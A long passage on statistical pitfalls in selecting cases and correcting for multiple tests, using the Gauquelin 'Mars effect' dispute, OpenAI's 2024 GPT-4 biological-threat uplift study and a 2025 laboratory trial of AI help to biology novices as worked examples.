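The Gauquelins collected data on 16,756 ordinary people to match 303 of their champions. About 17% of the ordinary people were Mars births, as Gauquelin had predicted. At that rate, 51.4 of the 303 champions should have been Mars births, but 66 were. The astronomer Dennis Rawlins did not believe in the Mars effect, but his *Report on the U.S. Test of the Gauquelins' "Mars Effect"* (1980) called this a clear success for Gauquelin that the sceptics should have reported openly. According to the Center for Inquiry (1997), the result meant that the effect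 was either genuine or due to errors in handling the data.

Zelen, Kurtz and Abell published a commentary in 1977 that concentrated on the 303 champions instead. Lippard's chronology of the dispute, *Skeptics and the "Mars Effect"* (1997), notes that the commentary did not discuss the overall result for ordinary people. The three sceptics divided the champions by birthplace and found 32% Mars births in Paris, 21% in the rest of France and 15% in Belgium. Only the Paris rate was significantly above chance, and they concluded that the effect was absent elsewhere.

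They had some reason to split the sample. Zelen had asked for a random sample, but the Gauquelins had included all 42 Parisian champions and taken the others only from regional capitals. Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu defend the split as a legitimate check on a non-random sample.

However, the regional groups, like the women in the aspirin trial, were too small to show that the effect was confined to Paris. The psychologist Richard Kammann, who left CSICOP over this dispute, writes in *The True Disbelievers* (1982) that a rate of 20.3% is significantly above chance among 500 people, but among 50 people the rate has to reach 26.7%. The 21% rate in the rest of France is almost exactly what Gauquelin claimed.

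The sceptics should have used an interaction test. Kammann reports that two people ran one and found no significant differences. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts Paris less than two standard deviations above the other regions combined. The sceptics also singled out Paris only after seeing all three rates.

They also dropped the nine women, three of whom were Mars births, from the sample. This raised the p-value for the whole group from about 0.02 to 0.04. Kurtz, Zelen and Abell (1980), in *Results of the U.S. Test of the "Mars Effect" Are Negative*, explain that about half of the ordinary people were women, so it was fairer to compare men with men. This is reasonable, and they dropped women from both groups, but they did so after seeing the results. They then argued that the result would not have been significant with one fewer Mars birth. That is true of any result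 just under the threshold, and one more Mars birth would have made the result stronger.

The original design could also have missed a real effect. Zelen had suggested using only 100 or 200 champions. With 100, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would detect a true rate of 21.65% only about a third of the time.

### The American champions

The two sides agreed that they needed new data. Kurtz, Zelen and Abell started with the American athletes in a general sports encyclopedia and leading players from directories of football and basketball. Many states refused to release birth records, so the sceptics obtained data for only 128 athletes, of whom 25 (19.5%) were Mars births. Gauquelin agreed that 128 athletes were too few. The sceptics then requested records for the remaining players in the same directories, and for athletes in directories of track and field and boxing.

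The final sample had 55 Mars births among 408 athletes, or 13.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.2% to 16.8%. Rawlins, who calculated the Mars positions, pointed out that this was nearly four standard deviations below Gauquelin's predicted rate. The result was strong evidence against an effect of the size Gauquelin had claimed for athletes of this standard.

In a reply printed alongside Rawlins's report, the Gauquelins said that the sceptics had included too many minor players. They separated 192 top athletes, the first 128 plus those from the track and field and boxing directories, from the other 216.

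| Group | Mars births | Expected by chance | Standard deviations from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 "top" athletes | 38 (20%) | 33.0 | +1.0 |
| 216 "minor" athletes | 17 (8%) | 37.1 | −3.6 |
| All 408 | 55 (13.5%) | 70.1 | −2.0 |

Almost all of the difference between the top athletes' 20% and the minor athletes' 8%, which the Gauquelins called "strikingly significant", comes from the minor athletes, who had far fewer Mars births than ordinary people. Gauquelin's theory predicts about 17% for them, and he and his wife admitted they could not explain the low figure. The top athletes were only one standard deviation above chance. When the Gauquelins tested smaller groups of stars, they compared them with the sample's own rate of 13.5% instead of 17%, which made an ordinary rate look high.

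Their complaint about the sample was partly fair. Gauquelin says that at a meeting in 1977 he asked the sceptics to include only great names and to leave out anyone born after 1950, when doctors induced more births. But nobody defined "great" precisely enough for a third person to apply. The sceptics' report also suggests they knew the 19.5% figure when they decided to expand the sample, and the expansion lowered the standard.

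The important difference is that the Gauquelins knew every athlete's Mars position when they divided the 408, while the sceptics requested the extra birth records without knowing where Mars had been. The sceptics therefore couldn't choose athletes who would lower the rate. In 1982 the Gauquelins published their own American collection, which kept the 192 and left out the 216.

Rawlins complained that all the other authors criticised each other for splitting samples after the fact, then did it themselves when they disliked a result. He recommended that before any future test, sceptics ask for the claimant's possible excuses and appoint neutral referees to judge the outcome.

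Suitbert Ertel, who later reanalysed Carlson's test, and his co-author Kenneth Irving suspected that someone had removed Mars births from the American data. They reasoned that a cheat would know about the key sectors but not about the narrow strips of sky just before them, which Gauquelin also considered favourable. The sample had 29 births in those strips, which seemed high compared with 55 in the key sectors. Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu simulated samples with no tampering. Of the simulated samples with 55 or fewer births in the key sectors, about 20% had at least as high a ratio of strip births to key-sector births. Sandhu also checked the original records and found they matched the published account.

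### The champions Gauquelin left out

The best evidence about Gauquelin's own selection comes from Ertel, who was sympathetic to him. In 1986, with Gauquelin's permission, Ertel searched his files and found 1,503 athletes whose data he had never published. Only 14.8% of them were Mars births, compared with 21.75% of the 2,888 he had published. Ertel and Irving concluded that Gauquelin had sometimes known the Mars positions and had been more willing to count borderline athletes as eminent if they were Mars births. The unpublished rate is 2.5 standard deviations below chance, as one would expect from this kind of sorting.

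Leaving out some champions could change a single study's result a lot. In 1979 Gauquelin reported 106 Mars births among 432 European champions, against an expected 74.2, which is about four standard deviations above chance. He had set aside 423 "lesser" champions, and Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu say that he never gave the American sceptics the list, despite repeated requests. Ertel's file contains 453 athletes in the main category of lesser champions, including some whom Gauquelin added later, and 61 of them (13.5%) are Mars births. Combining the two groups gives 167 Mars births among 885 champions, or 18.9%, only 1.3 standard deviations above chance. Adding lesser champions would also dilute a real effect that existed only in great ones, but that would not explain why the lesser champions' rate was below the roughly 17% expected by chance.

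Biased judgements of eminence do not explain the whole excess, however, because sorting athletes into two groups can't change the total. About 19.4% of all 4,391 athletes, published and unpublished, are Mars births, which is still nearly four standard deviations above 17.17%.

Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu suspect that Gauquelin also discarded some records. They looked at champions whose birth records were hard to find, for example because a sports dictionary gave the wrong birthplace. Of the 165 such champions in three of Gauquelin's collections, 30.9% were Mars births. The rate was low among similar champions whom a later French test found but who were missing from Ertel's file. This pattern would appear if Gauquelin had discarded doubtful records more readily when Mars was in the wrong place. But the three sceptics chose this category after the Mars positions were known, so their finding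 is post hoc too. Gauquelin died in 1991 and his files are gone, so nobody can check them.

### Ranking athletes by citations

Ertel tried to measure eminence without relying on anyone's judgement. *Update on the "Mars Effect"* (Ertel, 1992) describes how he counted the reference books that mention each athlete, on the assumption that better athletes appear in more books. He checked whether the share of Mars births rose with the number of citations. For American athletes, he used 21 reference sources and excluded births after 1950. He also used a wider definition of a Mars birth that added the strips just before the key sectors, which raised the rate expected by chance to 22.2%.

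| Citations | 408 athletes in the US test | 349 athletes in Gauquelin's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 21.4% |
| One | 21.5% | 21.3% |
| Two or more | 25.9% | 30.2% |
| p-value for the trend | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Ertel also found a steady rise across the 4,391 athletes in his full collection.

This improved on what either side had done before. The editors of sports books knew nothing about Mars, so their choices could not depend on it. Because the method ranks athletes instead of removing them, it can use the lesser ones whom Gauquelin had set aside. Other people can also repeat the count and check Ertel's work. *Ertel 4391*, a page about the dataset, says that the dataset includes the citation sources needed to reproduce the ranking.

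The American results are weaker than they look. The two columns are not independent, because Gauquelin's collection included the 192 athletes he had kept from the US test. In the larger sample, the 85 most-cited athletes had 22 Mars births, compared with about 19 expected by chance. The trend depends as much on a low rate among uncited athletes as on a high rate among famous ones.

Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu object that Ertel chose the reference books himself, added and dropped some between studies, and used none of the five directories from the US test. They add that a book may mention an athlete only in passing, or favour recent hopefuls over past champions. They also say the ranking gives believers two chances of success, because either a high overall rate or, failing that, a trend can be taken as support for Gauquelin. Finally, they say the idea came from Gauquelin's attempt to explain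 away the US test, so the same data can't confirm it.

That last objection is only partly right. Gauquelin had said in 1960, long before the US test, that the effect grows with eminence. But Ertel chose the citation count, the wider sectors and the grouping of athletes after the data were available, so the data could have influenced those choices.

Ertel had answered similar criticisms a year earlier in *On Dr. Nienhuys' stamping the evidence for a Mars effect* (1996). He says he picked the books after inspecting them on the shelves but before counting any citations, and then kept to the same set. He thinks it is wrong to rank athletes using the book that supplied their names, since an entry there is no further evidence of their eminence. He admits one exception, for his full collection, but says the trend was significant with or without that book.

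Ertel's best argument is that Gauquelin's bias would have weakened the trend instead of creating it. Gauquelin had included too many less eminent athletes with Mars births in the published group, which raised the rate at the bottom of the ranking. When Ertel added the unpublished athletes, the overall rate fell but the trend became steeper. This is a good answer to the charge that biased judgements of eminence produced the trend, but not to the suspicion that Gauquelin discarded some records. Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu suggest that athletes who appear in several books had more conflicting birth details, which gave Gauquelin more excuses to reject their records.

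The two sides also disagreed about whether the trend appears among French champions. Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu recounted the citations for 933 of them and said there was no trend. Ertel replied that they had used only one of the two books that supplied the names. When he used both, with his wider sectors, the rate rose unevenly from 23.1% among the least-cited champions to 28.8% among the most-cited. In both analyses the rate rises slightly, but the rise could easily be due to chance. A standard trend test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.14 on the sceptics' counts and 0.13 on Ertel's. Ertel reports p = 0.05 for a version that leaves out both books.

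The ranking was also hard to apply outside sport. Ertel and a colleague studied 1,083 members of the French Academy of Medicine. Most did not appear in biographical dictionaries, so the researchers ranked them by age at admission to the academy instead. When Ertel divided them into six groups, the numbers of Mars births were 40, 50, 45, 44, 47 and 47, with about 45 expected in each. These numbers vary less than they usually would by chance, although Ertel saw a rise followed by a fall.

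### The French test

A French sceptics' committee, CFEPP, tried to settle the matter by publishing its protocol in the magazine *Science & Vie* in October 1982, before collecting the data. The committee took names from two sports reference books, one of them suggested by Gauquelin, and applied minimum standards of achievement. Many of the champions were not new, because Gauquelin had already searched the same population. The committee wanted to see how much of the effect remained when someone other than Gauquelin chose the champions.

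After Nienhuys's corrections, the sample had 1,120 champions, of whom 207 (18.5%) were Mars births. The committee estimated the chance rate at 18.2% by shuffling the champions' birth data. Nienhuys estimated about 17.7%, and Ertel 17.5%. The committee's estimate may well have been wrong, but the result is null at all three rates. If the true rate were Gauquelin's 21.65%, a one-sided test on this sample would detect it about 95% of the time, so the null result is good evidence against that figure. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 21%, which includes the 19.4% in Ertel's combined collection.

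Gauquelin had the right to comment on the sample, and he proposed adding some champions and removing others. Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu say that he pointed out errors when correcting them would raise the rate, but not when it would lower the rate. The committee published his proposals but did not adopt them. Ertel accepts that the proposals were "overdrawn", but says that the committee had broken its own protocol by collecting birth times before letting Gauquelin comment on the names.

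Ertel's more serious charge is that the selection was not blind. About 63% of the champions were already in Gauquelin's collections, and Ertel says the committee had looked at their Mars positions. He also lists many omissions, including 13 French athletes born abroad and 13 players of Basque pelota, although the protocol did not require the committee to exclude them. By his figures, about 11 of these 26 were Mars births, compared with the four or five expected by chance.

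These criticisms are fair, and a protocol that leaves such cases open is not specific enough. But even if none of the 26 is in the corrected sample, adding them all would raise the rate only from 18.5% to about 19.0%, which is still less than 1.4 standard deviations above Ertel's own chance rate.

Ertel also argued for using the wider sectors that Gauquelin had proposed before the committee collected its data. The protocol specified the original two sectors. With the wider sectors, Ertel found that 25.0% of the 1,066 champions in the uncorrected sample were Mars births. Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu report that shuffling the data gives 23.6%, which would put the champions about one standard deviation above chance.

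In another analysis, Ertel shifted every birth time earlier and later by each whole number of hours from one to 11. Of the 23 versions, including the original, the true times gave the highest rate. If every version were equally likely to come first, there would be a one-in-23 chance of this happening by luck, and Ertel devised the test after seeing the data.

### Deciding who counts before seeing the outcomes

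In *Gauquelin's Mars Effect*, Nienhuys (2022) was amazed at how quickly sceptics had begun their own investigations without properly examining where the effect came from. They spent years on the chance rate, which Gauquelin had got right. A complete list of the athletes he had considered would have been more useful.

Anyone who selects cases should therefore set the inclusion criteria without seeing the outcomes, and publish the excluded cases. The criteria have to cover borderline cases, such as French champions born abroad or footballers with 19 caps. Someone who can't see the outcomes should apply the criteria, whether the cases are athletes or runs of an AI model. If the outcomes are already public, as they were for most French champions, an outsider who doesn't know them can still sort the cases.

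The list of excluded cases should give each case's outcome and the reason it was excluded, so that readers can put cases back and recalculate the result. Readers should also compare the rate among the excluded cases with the rate expected by chance. Gauquelin's theory predicts a rate near chance for minor athletes. A rate well below chance, as in his unpublished files, suggests that the outcomes influenced which cases were excluded.

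## Changing the correction for multiple tests: OpenAI's 2024 study of biological risk

A reanalysis can keep every case and score and change only the threshold for significance. Critics disputed that threshold in an experiment that OpenAI published in January 2024. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4, then one of its leading models, helped people find information about creating biological threats, and reported no statistically significant effect. The critics argued that the result was null only because OpenAI had corrected for too many tests. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment is a historical example of a problem of method and tells us little about current models.

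### The design and the footnote

The experiment in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) involved 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4. The experts got a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students got the standard version, which sometimes refused.

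OpenAI wanted to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. Every participant did the same five written research tasks. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

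| Average uplift (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The other three measures showed no clear change. OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each measure, on each task, in each group, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. None of the differences was significant. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to the accuracy result that "if we only assessed total accuracy, and therefore did not adjust for multiple comparisons", the difference "would be statistically significant".

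The footnote gives no p-value. It also doesn't specify whether the difference is the one for experts, for students or for everyone together.

### How much the correction matters

OpenAI does not state how many tests it corrected for. Five tasks, five measures and two groups make 50 possible tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. It would also be defensible to count 60 tests, by adding a test of the total score on each measure in each group, or 10, by including only the accuracy tests on individual tasks.

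The choice greatly affects statistical power. With 25 people in each group, a single test at the 0.05 level has about a 79% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.7 standard deviations. The table shows how that chance falls as the number of tests rises.

| Tests counted | Threshold | Chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (total accuracy in one group) | 0.05 | 79% |
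| 2 (total accuracy in each group) | 0.025 | 68% |
| 10 (accuracy on each task in each group) | 0.005 | 43% |
| 50 (every measure, task and group) | 0.001 | 23% |

The correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests are related, as they were here. The same people did all five tasks, and the same answers were scored for accuracy, completeness and innovation. In the extreme case where all 50 tests always gave the same result, a threshold of 0.001 would produce a false alarm in one study out of 1,000, instead of the intended one in 20.

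Adding measures that show no effect makes the threshold stricter for the measures that show one. If OpenAI had tested only accuracy and completeness, it would have run 20 tests with a threshold of 0.0025. Including innovation, time and difficulty lowered the threshold to 0.001. OpenAI had sensible reasons to record all three, but a developer that wanted a null result could make one more likely by measuring more things.

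### One overall test of accuracy

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised the study in a blog post in February 2024. He argued that a Bonferroni correction suits researchers who run many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that a language model makes people more accurate, and he said the company could have tested this with one t-test on total accuracy. He called the correction the opposite of p-hacking, and guessed that it was an honest mistake.

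This is the best part of his critique. OpenAI's summary leads with accuracy, and its scale gave a 10 only to an answer that successfully completed the task. A dangerous model is more likely to produce a modest improvement on every task than to improve all 50 results or only one of them, and separate tests are bad at detecting modest improvements.

Suppose GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by half a standard deviation on each task, and that scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.2. Averaging each person's five scores removes some of the noise, so the improvement in the averages would be about 0.83 standard deviations. A single test of the averages at the 0.05 level would detect this improvement about 90% of the time. A test of any one task at the 0.001 level would detect the improvement only 8% of the time, and at least one of the five tests would detect it no more than about a third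 of the time.

Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that a researcher needs a correction if she plans to make a single claim if any of several tests is significant. If she makes a separate claim from each test, a correction only reduces her statistical power. OpenAI discussed accuracy, completeness and the other measures separately, so by his rule most of its conclusions did not call for the correction.

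But OpenAI also wanted the experiment to serve as a "tripwire", a warning that a model needs more caution and further testing. If a significant result on any of 50 independent tests triggers the warning, a harmless model will trigger it 92% of the time without a correction. One of Marcus's readers similarly objected that a study with dozens of outcomes obviously has to correct for them. That is right if any of those outcomes could have decided the question, but a study with one primary outcome avoids the problem without losing as much power as it would with a correction.

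OpenAI did not specify a primary outcome. Its report mentions no preregistration or analysis plan, and none appears to be public. So nobody can show that OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as the deciding test, or planned to correct for every measure, before the results came in. Marcus chose his test after reading in a footnote that the result would be significant. But his reason for choosing it doesn't depend on the result, and the footnote came from OpenAI, which had the most to lose from it.

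A critic who accepted the case for an overall test could still choose between a few versions of it. Testing accuracy separately in experts and students would make two tests, with a threshold of 0.025. Treating completeness as equally important would make four, with a threshold of 0.0125. The footnote omits the p-value needed to tell whether the accuracy result passes either threshold.

Marcus did not calculate it either. He relied on the footnote and quoted an academic friend who expected a more elaborate test (analysis of covariance) to show a "massively significant" effect. The footnote supports only a p-value below 0.05. Analysis of covariance also adjusts for other facts about the participants, and choosing those facts after seeing the results would create the same freedom that produced the Beatles experiment's false finding that students became younger. OpenAI offered data downloads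 with its report, so a critic could have tried to run the simple test and publish the result.

He also complained that OpenAI had not given its p-values or named its statistical test. OpenAI does name its tests in the appendix, and reports that it got the same outcome when it repeated the comparisons with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses ranks instead of averages. He was right that the p-value for total accuracy is missing.

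OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The reader who defended the correction also wrote that a power analysis and a proper preregistration should solve the study's methodological problems. A preregistration that named a primary outcome would at least have made clear in advance which test counted.

### Five tasks out of five

OpenAI had treated an accuracy score of 8 or more as a sign of concern and counted how many people reached it on each task. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. In his next argument, Marcus compared this to getting five tails from five coin tosses, which has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 0.03, and concluded that the result was significant "even by that crude measure".

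The comparison with coins fails because the five results aren't independent. The same 50 experts did every task, so if the random assignment happened to put more capable researchers in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on all five tasks even if the model were useless. If the differences between the two groups on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.2, all five would favour the GPT-4 group by luck about 8% of the time, ignoring ties. With a correlation of 0.5, this would happen about 17% of the time.

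Marcus also picked out the experts after seeing the results. If improvement on all five tasks in either group would have prompted the same argument, the chance of seeing it in at least one group is 1 − (31/32)² = 6%, even if the tasks are independent. Only the experts had the version of GPT-4 without refusals, which was a reason to expect a larger effect in them, but he does not use it to justify his choice.

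OpenAI ran a test that deals with the first problem by using one number per person. It counted the tasks each person completed at or above the threshold, then compared the counts between the two groups. At thresholds of 7 and 8, experts with GPT-4 did better, and OpenAI called the effects moderately large, but they were not significant. OpenAI does not mention a correction when explaining this analysis. Marcus himself says that the threshold of 8 was arbitrary and that thresholds discard information, which is a good reason to prefer the average scores to either version of the threshold argument.

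From the same counts, he concluded that experts were helped and that non-experts were not much of a worry. This claim compares two subgroups, so it needs an interaction test. The uplift in accuracy was 0.63 points larger for experts than for students. If the footnote refers to the experts, and the students' scores varied about as much, a p-value between 0.05 and 0.001 implies that this gap is about 0.8 to 1.7 times its standard error, the amount by which chance typically shifts such a gap. The data are therefore compatible with equal uplift in both groups. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the two groups used different versions of the model. OpenAI also warned against comparing the groups, since its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

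### Four experts against one

On one of the five tasks, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored 8 or more, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus wrote that, on one interpretation, experts were four times more likely to succeed with the model. He called it "shocking" that neither OpenAI nor the media had noted this.

Five of the 50 experts reached the threshold, four of them in the GPT-4 group. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the model made no difference. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five people out of 50, and in 369,380 of them at least four come from the GPT-4 group, so the one-sided p-value is 0.17. OpenAI used Barnard's test, which is usually a little better at detecting differences in small tables like this one, and also found nothing significant.

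That p-value is too favourable to Marcus, because he chose this task from five and this group from two. The ratio of four is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 33. The data therefore fit a model that halves the number of high scores about as well as one that multiplies it by 30. "Succeed" is also too strong for a score of 8, when OpenAI reserved 10 for a complete answer on paper.

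Marcus reasonably presented the comparison as a reason for a larger study. Later accounts have been less careful. The newsletter article *Uplift* says that he reanalysed OpenAI's data and reached a different conclusion. It gives the figures of four and one without a p-value and doesn't mention the other tasks.

### Reading the null result as reassurance

Others also cited the null result without its uncertainty. Two days after OpenAI published, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, advised the US standards agency that current models "do not seem to significantly increase biological risk". They cited the study together with a similar one from the think tank RAND, and added that the models were advancing rapidly. But they used "significantly" to mean "enough to matter", whereas in the study it meant "enough to pass a statistical test".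 Semafor treated the uplift as real but small in its headline, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*.

OpenAI encouraged this reading by concluding that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The study was too small to rule out a larger uplift, and OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects.

The footnote lets us estimate how high the limit is. If it refers to the experts, their one-sided p-value for total accuracy was no higher than 0.05. The 95% confidence interval around the uplift of 0.88 points would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 if the p-value were exactly 0.05, and from about 0.3 to 1.4 if it were 0.001. Either way, the data do not exclude an uplift well over a point. OpenAI had not decided in advance what size of uplift would be dangerous, and said that more research was needed to find out.

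Marcus is right that a null result of this kind doesn't show that the model is harmless. But he also doubted there would be "any question about significance" with a larger sample, which assumes the effect is real. If the true uplift were zero, a larger sample would probably bring the estimate closer to zero.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, took a middle position. He thought both OpenAI's study and RAND's should guide further research and not be treated as definitive. He also wrote that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant". This goes beyond the footnote, which covers only total accuracy.

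Walsh also pointed out a weakness that changing the threshold can't fix. Someone who missed an early step in a task got no credit for later steps, so a nearly complete answer could score about as low as an empty one. OpenAI used this rule because in practice an early failure would prevent the later steps, but the rule could have hidden some of the help that people got from the model. The study could also have understated that help because some participants in the GPT-4 groups never used the model, and students spent time trying to get around its refusals.

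### When a missed risk costs more than a false alarm

OpenAI questioned the statistical methods it had used. It wrote that standard methods aim to limit false positives, but that for evaluations of risk "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives". Missing a risk could mean releasing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe, whereas a false alarm might delay a product or lead to an unnecessary study.

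Medical statisticians have made the same argument about side effects. Berry (2012), in *Discussion of "Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Trial Safety Issues"*, says that Bonferroni corrections are inappropriate for safety data because each added comparison makes it harder to show that a drug is unsafe. He prefers to analyse related effects together. If a drug seems to increase both nausea and vomiting, each result makes the other more believable, and the evidence is weaker if only nausea rises.

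The expert results fit that description, since accuracy and completeness rose by similar amounts. But both measures came from the same answers, so they are not independent evidence. OpenAI also suspected that completeness rose partly because language models write at length, while people using the internet don't always record every detail they find.

To see how the threshold should change when one error is worse than the other, we can add up the expected loss from both. The expected loss from a false alarm is the chance that there is no effect, times the threshold, times the loss a false alarm causes. The expected loss from a missed risk is the chance that there is an effect, times the chance of missing it, times the loss that missing it causes. Suppose there are 25 people in each group, a 20% chance that the model has an effect, and any effect would be 0.7 standard deviations. The less serious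 error causes a loss of 1 unit.

| Relative cost of the errors | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed risk costs 10 times as much | 1.54 | 0.47 | **0.26** |
| Both cost the same | 0.15 | **0.08** | 0.17 |
| A false alarm costs 10 times as much | **0.16** | 0.44 | 1.61 |

The lowest figure in each row is in bold. These inputs are invented, but they show that a threshold of 0.001 is a poor fit for OpenAI's own view of the errors. Among these three options, 0.001 is best only when a false alarm is worse than a missed risk. If a missed risk is ten times as bad as a false alarm, even the usual 0.05 is too strict.

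The answer depends heavily on the inputs, so the harm assigned to each kind of error has to be set before anyone sees the results. If the p-value were 0.12, a developer could argue that false alarms delay useful products and keep the threshold at 0.05, while a critic could argue that pandemics are catastrophic and raise it to 0.20. Both arguments are reasonable, but the choice between them decides whether the result counts as significant, so making it after seeing the p-value would be another forking path.

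It also matters who judges how serious each error is. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) observes that scientists may worry more about missing a discovery, and the public about being misled. In a safety evaluation, much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on the public, so the developer's own estimate of these harms is not enough.

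An economic argument for corrections has a similar problem. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021) finds that a correction is appropriate to the extent that research costs the same however many hypotheses it tests. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of tests, no correction is needed. In OpenAI's study, extra measures were cheap once the participants were in the room, which seems to favour a correction. But one of the model's main examples is a drug company seeking approval, which benefits from a positive result, whereas a company testing its own product for dangers benefits from a null one. Cheap extra tests combined with a correction therefore work in that company's favour.

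A lenient threshold makes more sense if crossing it has mild consequences. A threshold of 0.20 would flag one harmless model in five, which is tolerable if the response is a larger study but not if it is a ban. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, examines tests that use several thresholds at once, with a different decision for each outcome. In a safety evaluation, a p-value below 0.20 might trigger a second study and one below 0.01 might trigger restrictions on the model. Using several thresholds avoids the need to find a single best one, which is very sensitive to estimates that nobody can make precisely.

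### What OpenAI could have reported

OpenAI would have avoided much of this dispute by stating how many tests it ran and printing the p-values. Some more recent AI studies do this well. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI safety, lists 18 planned comparisons, three for each of six models, and a corrected threshold of 0.0028, which 16 of the comparisons met. It also gives the smallest difference the study could reliably detect, 10 to 13 percentage points, and warns that repeated runs of the same model are not independent.

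*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) had 25 comparisons for each outcome and used the Benjamini-Hochberg method instead of Bonferroni. This method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of getting any. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. With 50 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.001, as with Bonferroni, but if the ten smallest are all below 0.01, all ten count as significant. The method suits a study in which many results move a little in the same direction. The study reports both raw and corrected p-values, so readers who disagree with the choice can apply a different correction.

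A correction that researchers choose after seeing the p-values is as suspect as any other choice they make at that point. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, guidance from a dental research journal, recommends that researchers have one primary outcome and name any correction in the protocol. OpenAI could have named the experts' total accuracy as the primary outcome and reported the other measures as exploratory.

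Marcus asked for much the same thing in a follow-up, with more experts and "a single preregistered test with no Bonferroni correction". Such a study would need about 70 experts in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. With a threshold of 0.001, it would need about 155 in each group. In this field, adding participants increases risk as well as expense. OpenAI had kept its sample small partly because every participant would learn more about creating biological threats.

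## Pooling outcomes after the main result is null: a laboratory trial of AI help

OpenAI's study had no primary outcome, so its critics could argue about which test should have decided the question. A larger trial in 2025 had one, and the result for it was null. The researchers then combined outcomes they had planned to analyse separately and found signs that AI had helped a little.

### Nine successes among 153 people

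*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer.

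Participants worked on five tasks for eight weeks without guidance. Three tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) were the core of the trial because together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were measuring RNA and a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid. The preregistered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

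Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The one-sided p-value is 0.759.

Hong and colleagues replaced the test named in their preregistration with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better. After the study ended, they cut the threshold for success at producing a virus to a fifth of its original level, because of limits on the materials participants had received. They made both changes before they knew who had been in which group, and applied them to everyone. Neither choice could have depended on whether AI seemed to help, so the forking-paths problem does not arise.

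### What was planned and what came later

The trial produced many results besides the primary outcome, and they are easy to mix up. How much trust each one deserves depends on when the researchers chose the analysis behind it.

| Analysis | When chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Planned, primary | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without (p = 0.759) |
| Growing cells | Planned, secondary | 69% with AI, 55% without (p = 0.059) |
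| Assembling DNA | Planned, secondary | 16% with AI, 18% without (p = 0.752) |
| Producing a virus | Planned, secondary | 18% with AI, 12% without (p = 0.192) |
| Measuring RNA | Planned, secondary | 10% with AI, 7% without (p = 0.290) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | Planned, supporting | 80% with AI, 63% without (p = 0.025) |
| One partial milestone in each of these four tasks | Planned | Higher with AI on three of the four (lowest p = 0.084) |
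| Pooled model of all five tasks | Post hoc | 1.42 times the success on a typical task (0.74–2.62) |
| Progress through 22 steps | Not listed as planned | Higher with AI at 21 steps |

Of the individual tasks, growing cells has the strongest evidence of a real effect. The p-value falls from 0.059 to 0.025 if we count only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Dropping people after random assignment can make groups less comparable, as it did when the STICH investigators regrouped heart patients by the treatment they received. The risk is smaller here because the two groups lost similar numbers (13 with AI and 12 without) and a committee decided who qualified without knowing their groups. The estimated benefit rose only from 14 to 17 percentage points, so the two results are much closer than their p-values suggest.

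Hong and colleagues had planned not to correct for testing four secondary outcomes, since each reflects a separate skill. Rubin's argument would support that. But a reader who picks out the cell task because it had the lowest p-value needs a correction. The Bonferroni threshold for four tests is 0.0125, and neither p-value is below it.

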